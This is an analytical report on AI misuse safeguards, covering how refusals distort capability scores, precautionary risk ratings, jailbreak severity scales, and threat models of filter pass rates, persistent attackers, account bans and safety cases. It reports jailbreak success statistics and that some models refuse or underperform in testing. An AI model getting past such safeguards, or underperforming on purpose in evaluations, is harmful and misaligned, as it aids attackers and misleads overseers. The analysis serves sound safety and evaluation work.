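Suppose a model could correctly answer 70% of the questions in a biology test, but it refuses 30% of the test's questions at random. It scores 49% if the tester counts refusals as failures and 79% if the tester counts them as successes. The gap between these two scores always equals the refusal rate, so a reader who knows that rate can work out one score from the other. Leaving out the refused questions gives the right answer here, 70%, but only because the model refuses at random. If it mostly refused the hardest questions, this method would make it look more capable than it is.

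Refusals can lower a model's score on a capability test, as OpenAI found in a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave a safe completion on 30% of the questions, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex and almost none for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than related models, which OpenAI attributes to the refusals. OpenAI therefore counts refusals and safe completions as successes when it applies its capability thresholds.

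The alternative is to test a version that doesn't refuse. For much of its biology and chemistry testing of Mythos 5, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. That version is closer to what an attacker with a good jailbreak would have. But it still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of tasks. It also came from an earlier stage of training, and Anthropic didn't directly compare it with the final model, though it expected the two to have similar dangerous abilities.

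Removing refusals can also make a model perform worse. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two such tests with its safeguards than without them. They recommend testing both versions, and want developers to report which safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to get past them, and how many questions the model refused.

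### What "cannot rule out" tells the reader

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections, because neither company could rule out that its model had crossed a capability threshold. A rating made on this basis doesn't mean that anyone has seen the model demonstrate the dangerous capability.

The uncertainty comes partly from how the tests work. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, point out that a poor score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but a high score is ambiguous. In an invented example, 20 of 100 models could really help an amateur make a weapon, and 19 of those pass the test. Of the other 80, 48 also pass, because answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work. Only 1 of the 33 models that fail could help, compared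 with 19 of the 67 that pass.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the test | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| Fails the test | 1 | 32 | 3% |

If a model fails the assessment, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 3%, while a pass raises it only to 28%. If the harm is bad enough, a 28% chance is a good reason to add a filter, but it is poor support for a headline that the model can help build a weapon.

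Two models with the same rating can have very different abilities. OpenAI gave both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 a High rating, although only GPT-5.4 could solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios. A rating given as a precaution can also look like one based on measured ability. OpenAI rated Astra Critical after the model had built working attacks, so that rating is much stronger evidence of ability than GPT-5.3-Codex's precautionary High rating.

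Another drawback of precautionary ratings is that they reduce the need to find out more. Anthropic says that once it has put the necessary protections in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold. For known biological weapons, it would classify Mythos 5 as over the threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". This is a sensible way to use limited testing time, but if Anthropic later wants to loosen the filter, it may have no precise measurement to justify doing so.

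A company can loosen a precautionary filter after better tests without contradicting itself, because it had only said that it didn't know whether the filter was needed. If it loosens the filter without better tests, it still doesn't know, and it should explain its other reason for the change.

### Do companies exaggerate the danger or play it down?

An alarming assessment attracts attention and makes a product sound powerful, while a reassuring one avoids delays and safeguards that annoy customers. Ho and Berg see avoiding those delays and safeguards as an incentive to test or report too little. Outside testers should find weaker abilities than companies announced if the companies exaggerate, and stronger ones if they play the danger down.

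Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, checked the first suspicion in June 2026. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers the jump in writing exploits clear, partly because the gap was large on newer tests where models were not yet close to the maximum score. The analysis is independent, but some of the scores come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

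The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was much weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million of free usage for the project, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. On curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI's review supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting vulnerabilities but leaves its claim of a leap in finding them unproven.

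The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also ran early checkpoints of Mythos 5 on simulated networks. It judged that the model could attack a small company's network if security was weak and the attacker was already inside. The model completed one such attack in 6 of 10 attempts. No one was defending these networks, so the result doesn't show that the model could beat an alert security team. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models from several developers. It finds that they now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that in 2025 they began to complete hacking tasks that typically need ten years of experience.

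Biology is harder to judge. In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed the published tests of eight companies and found none for biological risk from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Most of the publicly described benchmarks had become so easy that they no longer separated good models from better ones, and the companies described their private tests too briefly for anyone to check them. For example, Anthropic set a danger level at five times the average score of people using only the internet. That average was 25%, which implies a danger level of 125%, and Anthropic didn't explain whether the scale went that high.

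None of the tests fully covered physical skill or access to a laboratory, which sceptics consider the main obstacles to making a weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that policy should be based on more precise threat models and on realistic, properly controlled experiments. Ho and Berg accept much of this criticism but still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Opus 4, since the tests showed that the danger was plausible and couldn't rule it out. I find that a convincing reason for a precaution, though it doesn't establish the danger.

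SecureBio, a non-profit that builds many of these tests, is trying to close the gap. In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai describes using real laboratories to check protocols written by AI.

The second suspicion also has some support. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. OpenAI had run a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio ran a harder version, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's version had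 hidden a real improvement, though probably not deliberately, since SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out.

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. This comparison makes Google's results look more worrying.

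AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that companies report strong results in biology and hacking, then conclude that the model is safe enough without explaining why. It also argues that companies fail to get their models' best performance in testing, and that outsiders can't tell how much this matters.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and is separate from METR's later review of the July models. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but considers the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and by the absence of public reports of the model automating a whole field.

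Outsiders have mostly confirmed the dangerous abilities that companies report, so these reviews give little support to the idea that companies invent them. Some of the companies' tests have even made models look weaker or less worrying than they were. The bigger problem is that companies often don't explain how they get from a score to a conclusion about danger. Later changes to a filter are then hard to assess, because readers don't know which result the filter originally depended on.

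### What a credible notice of change would contain

A company could prevent much of this confusion by publishing a short notice with each filter change. The table lists what the notice would need to include and compares this with Anthropic's August announcement about Fable 5's biology filter.

| What the notice should give | What Anthropic gave in August |
|---|---|
| The configuration: model version, affected users and fallback model | Fable 5, with Opus 5 as the fallback |
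| The old and new scope | Broad subjects, such as everyday health (now mostly allowed) and virology (still blocked) |
| Harmless requests blocked, before and after | An 85% fall in biology fallbacks, which can include correct blocks |
| Harmful requests missed, before and after | A statement that the filter would "still generally trigger" |
| The capability result behind the decision | A statement that the model could still give significant uplift, with no new test |

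The company should measure both error rates by running the old and new filters on the same set of requests. It should count errors under both the old and new scopes, because a change of scope can remove misses from the count.

Totals can hide changes that matter to an attacker. Suppose the old and new filters each miss 30 of 1,000 harmful requests, but not the same 30. The miss rate hasn't changed, yet up to 30 requests that the old filter caught now get through. The notice should therefore give the number of requests that only the new filter misses.

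The size of the test matters too. If a filter misses none of 300 harmful requests, its true miss rate on requests like those could still be about 1%, since a filter with that rate would have a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 requests without a miss. It would also need a separate set of disguised requests.

Companies can reasonably object that a detailed notice would help attackers. For capability reports, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the company leave the sensitive details out of the public version, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. This would also work for notices, and the same body could keep the test requests so that the company can't train its filter on them.

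The last item, the capability result, would add the most credibility if the company also said what would change its mind. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three reports they studied named a specific result that would disprove its conclusions. For instance, when Anthropic opened source-code searches to everyone in September, it could have committed to restricting them again if its model found serious flaws that Opus 5 missed.

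## Threat modelling when refusals can change

Even a complete notice of a filter change doesn't tell a threat modeller how much more harm to expect. A first estimate needs four numbers, multiplied together:

expected harms per year = attempts × chance of passing the filter × chance of escaping later detection × chance that the help leads to harm

In an invented example, 200 people a year ask a model for help with an attack. The filter misses 1% of their requests, so 2 of them get an answer. The company's later checks catch half of those, and each remaining attacker has a 5% chance of causing harm that they couldn't have caused without the model. That gives 0.05 expected harms a year, or an average of one every 20 years. If a looser filter misses 10% of requests, the expected number rises to 0.5 a year, or one every two years.

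The 0.05 is too uncertain to use as a forecast. If each of the four numbers behind it could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could be anywhere from 81 times smaller to 81 times larger. The comparison between the two filters is much more reliable, because the other three numbers cancel out. A tenfold rise in the pass rate means a tenfold rise in expected harm, whether there are 20 attackers or 2,000.

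They cancel only if they stay the same, though. A company may loosen its filter because its monitoring has improved. If the share of successful attackers who escape detection fell from 50% to 5% while the pass rate rose from 1% to 10%, expected harm would stay at 0.05. So when a company cites better monitoring, the useful question is whether the monitoring has improved as much as the filter has loosened. (The estimate also ignores the benefit to harmless users, which the decision rule for thresholds weighs against the harm.)

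### Attackers who keep trying

The example gives each attacker one try, but a real attacker whose request fails can reword it. If every try is independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − m)^k

where m is the share of harmful requests that the filter misses. Over 50 tries, the 1% filter lets 39.5% of attackers through and the 10% filter lets 99.5% through. With 200 attackers, expected harms rise to about 2 and 5 a year. The stricter filter is now only 2.5 times better, not ten times.

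Account bans restore much of the difference, because every blocked try gives the company evidence about the account. Suppose the company closes the account with probability b after each blocked try. With no limit on tries, the attacker's chance of getting through before a ban is m ÷ (m + (1 − m) × b). The table stops at 50 tries, but this limit has little effect once there are bans.

| Chance that a block leads to a ban | Attackers who pass a 1% filter | Attackers who pass a 10% filter |
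|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 16.0% | 68.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 35.7% |

With a 20% chance of a ban, the stricter filter is again more than seven times better. But these figures assume one account per attacker. An attacker with ten unconnected accounts would have about a 39% chance of getting past the 1% filter, almost the same as with no bans.

The chance of detecting an attacker later also depends on how many answers the attacker needs. If offline review has a 3% chance of catching each harmful answer, an attacker who needs 50 answers has a 78% chance of being caught (1 − 0.97⁵⁰), while one who needs only one answer, such as a single exploit, has a 3% chance. Using one detection rate for all attacks would therefore overstate the danger from long biology projects or understate the danger from a quick exploit.

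### Are the tries independent?

Independence is a strong assumption, and it can make the formula overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. A filter that detects a dangerous subject will probably block the fiftieth rewording for the same reason as the first, so repetition helps the attacker less than the formula predicts. But attackers also learn from each block, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed.

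Competition results on Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* don't fit the simple formula well. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages got past the safeguards. At that rate, anyone who sent 100 independent messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one success. Participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average, yet only 26% of participants ever succeeded. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages. Those who succeeded averaged about 133 successes each, which suggests that skilled people found techniques they could reuse.

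An attack's chance of success also depends on the length of the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that 2.74% of single-message attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 24.68% of attacks spread over several messages. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was about 35 percentage points lower in the longer conversations. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, so a threat modeller can't calculate one from the other and needs both measurements.

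Attackers also share what they find. If nobody passes a filter in 99 years out of 100, but a public jailbreak lets all 200 attackers through in the other year, the average pass rate is still 1%. The expected number of harms is also still 0.05 a year, but all five happen in the same year. A company or government that has to respond then faces a very different problem from one harm every 20 years.

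### Measuring help against a moving baseline

The last number in the product, the chance that the help leads to harm, counts only uplift over what attackers could do without the model. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that this baseline keeps changing because a hacking capability that is advanced today may be routine defensive practice later.

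Anthropic built this idea into the draft severity scale it published after Fable 5's return. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on the four axes Anthropic proposed in June: capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability.

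The reviewer adds the scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level but not lower it. It might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak exposes a serious unknown flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy to find it is.

This last rule is why a jailbreak that gets a model to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021 but is CJS-0 today. In the product, the attacker's chance of causing harm may be the same in both years, but today the attacker has that chance without the model.

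Zero severity means that this jailbreak adds no danger, but the attack itself can still do harm. A hospital that still runs unpatched software is just as exposed as before. The score therefore helps in deciding how urgently a developer should respond, but it would mislead anyone who used it to decide how urgently the hospital should respond.

#### Who sets the baseline?

For the Amazon bypass, Anthropic chose the comparison models, ran the tests, and concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unusual. Officials had taken a more serious view. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the technique apparently gave researchers information useful for cyberattacks, and that the government acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The two accounts are compatible, because information can be useful to attackers and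 also available elsewhere. But someone would score the bypass near zero only if they accepted Anthropic's baseline.

Developers have an interest in a low score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that they dispute how serious a reported jailbreak is and decide alone how quickly to fix it. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release for many of these companies, and so has first-hand experience but also a stake in how companies treat outside testers. Letting an independent body choose the comparison tools would address much of the complaint.

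Another problem is whether to count help that attackers can get only by jailbreaking a rival's model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) tested four models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. If Grok and Gemini set the baseline, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gave the same help would score close to zero. That score would be accurate while the rivals' safeguards stayed weak, but it would also let the least careful developer lower the score for everyone, much as the competitor clauses in safety frameworks do. Open-weight models are a firmer baseline because nobody can withdraw them.

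Adding the scores could also rank a technique that gives attackers very little above one that lets experts do severe damage. Anthropic scores capability gain from 0 to 4. If the other axes use the same range and count equally, a public, easy and broad technique with little capability gain would total 13 (1 + 4 + 4 + 4). A secret technique that lets experts do severe damage across many targets would total 12 (4 + 4 + 4 + 0). Anthropic could raise the second technique's level, but a scale that multiplied capability gain by the other scores would need fewer such corrections.

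The scale also leaves out how many people are attempting jailbreaks and how likely the company is to catch them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with two decades of scoring ordinary software flaws. CVSS, the best-known of those systems, rates how severe a flaw is, and security teams later added a separate score, EPSS, for how likely attackers are to exploit it. Jailbreak scores need a similar measure of likelihood alongside them before they can be used to estimate risk. Work on the scale has continued across the industry, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

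### A separate estimate for each configuration

Attackers who use one company's models don't all face the same filter. The next example, also invented, divides the 200 attackers among the configurations they might use. About 158 of the 160 who try the public model are blocked and sent to a fallback model, which also refuses some requests.

| Configuration | Attackers | Pass the filter | Escape detection | Help leads to harm | Expected harms per year |
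|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 160 | 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.040 |
| Fallback model, after a block | 158 | 50% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.079 |
| Older release still on sale | 35 | 40% | 50% | 1% | 0.070 |
| Trusted access, through stolen accounts | 5 | 90% | 50% | 5% | 0.113 |
| Total | | | | | 0.302 |

The public filter's misses cause only 13% of the expected harm, while five stolen accounts cause more than a third. Improving the filter further would therefore reduce the harm only a little, but better account security could reduce it a good deal. The filter still matters, because if it missed 10% instead of 1%, the total expected harm would more than double, to about 0.65.

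An attacker whom the newest model refuses can try an older one. Weidener and colleagues were still able to test Claude Opus 4.5 in May 2026, after two successors had come out. The table also needs rows for other companies' models if the aim is to estimate total danger rather than one company's share.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. When Cisco's testers turned on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-message attacks fell by about 45 percentage points. If users can turn reasoning off, attackers can too, so the threat model needs a separate row for the model with reasoning off.

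An attacker who steals the weights faces no filter, so the estimate for that row has to come from a test without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that results only with safeguards, or only without them, are misleading, and finds that companies rarely evaluate both versions. A threat modeller who has only the results with safeguards can fill in the public row but has to guess at the rows for stolen weights and trusted access.

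### When a measurement goes out of date

In October 2026 SecureBio began running its BioTIER test regularly on models from ten developers. The test has 542 prompts in three groups: the most dangerous topics, risky research that verified scientists should be able to do, and biology that should be open to everyone. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between 6 October and 5 November most scores stayed flat, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

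A refusal rate is therefore a measurement taken on a particular day. A useful record includes the date, the configuration and settings, the kind of account, the test prompts and the number of tries. SecureBio tracks both refusals of hazardous prompts and answers to harmless ones. It is right to track both, because a jump in answers to harmless prompts wouldn't by itself show whether attackers also got more help.

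Such a record can go out of date within weeks. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic replaced the cybersecurity classifier within 22 days and the biology classifier 37 days after that. A yearly review would have missed both changes. METR's sample safety framework (2025) calls for a review at least once a year or after material changes. The second condition is more useful if the threat modeller decides in advance which changes count.

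| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New classifier, scope or classifier threshold | Chance of passing the filter |
| New main model or fallback model | Chance that the help leads to harm |
| New trusted-access tier, or looser entry rules | Attackers in each configuration |
| Public universal jailbreak | Chance of passing, for all attackers at once |
| Change in data retention, monitoring or bans | Chance of escaping detection |
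| A rival or open-weight model that gives the same help | The baseline for uplift |
| A revised safety framework | Which safeguards to count on at all |
| New evidence about who is trying | Number and skill of attackers |

The last row is easy to neglect because companies seldom publish such evidence. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes an exception. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. This fits Anthropic's shift in concern from amateurs to trained teams. The total number of cases is unknown because Anthropic may not detect them all. If it detects half, there were about ten, and if it detects a tenth, there were about 50.

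### Planning for the filter to fail

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a threat model needs to estimate the expected harm while the filter isn't working. In the first example, a public jailbreak that let everyone past the filter would raise expected harms from 0.05 to 5 a year. If the company took a month to fix it, that month would add about 0.42 expected harms, more than the usual total for eight years. If the fix took a day, that day would add about 0.014. Fixing a jailbreak quickly can therefore reduce expected harm more than a small improvement to the filter.

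This calculation assumes that attackers can finish within the gap, but many can't. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The simulated attackers are novices who need weeks or months, and some are partway through a project when the jailbreak appears. Risk rises quickly after that, but with the example settings it takes three months to cross the acceptable limit. A developer who can fix the filter or restrict access within one month stays below that limit.

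The simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. That seems optimistic, because news of a working jailbreak would probably attract people who had not bothered before. Clymer and colleagues also leave open the problem of attacks that take only a few days. A month's delay would be far too long for someone who needs one working exploit.

### Testing these rules against a safety case

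The work by Clymer and colleagues is an example of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, or that safeguards control a dangerous model. Every change in filters affects the second argument but not the first.

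Clymer and colleagues write the second kind. Instead of a pass rate, they measure how long skilled testers need to get harmful requests answered. Their estimate of annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that an attacker who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. They calculate R with the safeguarded model and again with no model, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards work by adding time. Suppose a project needs 300 answers at 10 a day, and getting past the filter adds 60 days, so that a 30-day project takes 90. If 40% of attackers would spend 30 days but only 5% would spend 90, the filter deters seven in eight of those who would otherwise have finished, even though each of them could have beaten it eventually.

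This accounts for persistence better than counting independent attempts, because the testers' times reflect what they learn along the way. Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately and add the time lost to a ban. They still model attempts as independent, and they acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false and its numbers are highly uncertain. They therefore choose pessimistic values, but warn that too much pessimism would burden companies with false alarms.

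The rules about dates and failure fit this example well. Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue while the model is on sale, with testers searching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute likewise asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and judge whether all of this is enough. It also recommends outside review and a public version of the argument.

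Support for separate configurations is weaker. The example covers one assistant, one route to harm and novices with less than $30,000. A developer would need further arguments for trusted access, older releases and well-funded teams. Companies have not published anything as complete as this example, even for their main models. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* says that OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, have decent evidence that their biology safeguards are robust, but not a full, valid safety case.

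The largest gap concerns developers deliberately loosening their own safeguards. One claim in the example is that the developer will maintain or improve the safeguards for as long as the model is available. This rests on the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards. But Anthropic itself narrowed Fable 5's biology filter. Before switching on a looser filter, a developer relying on such a safety case would have to rerun the tests on it and redo the estimate, because the original argument applies only to the previous filter.
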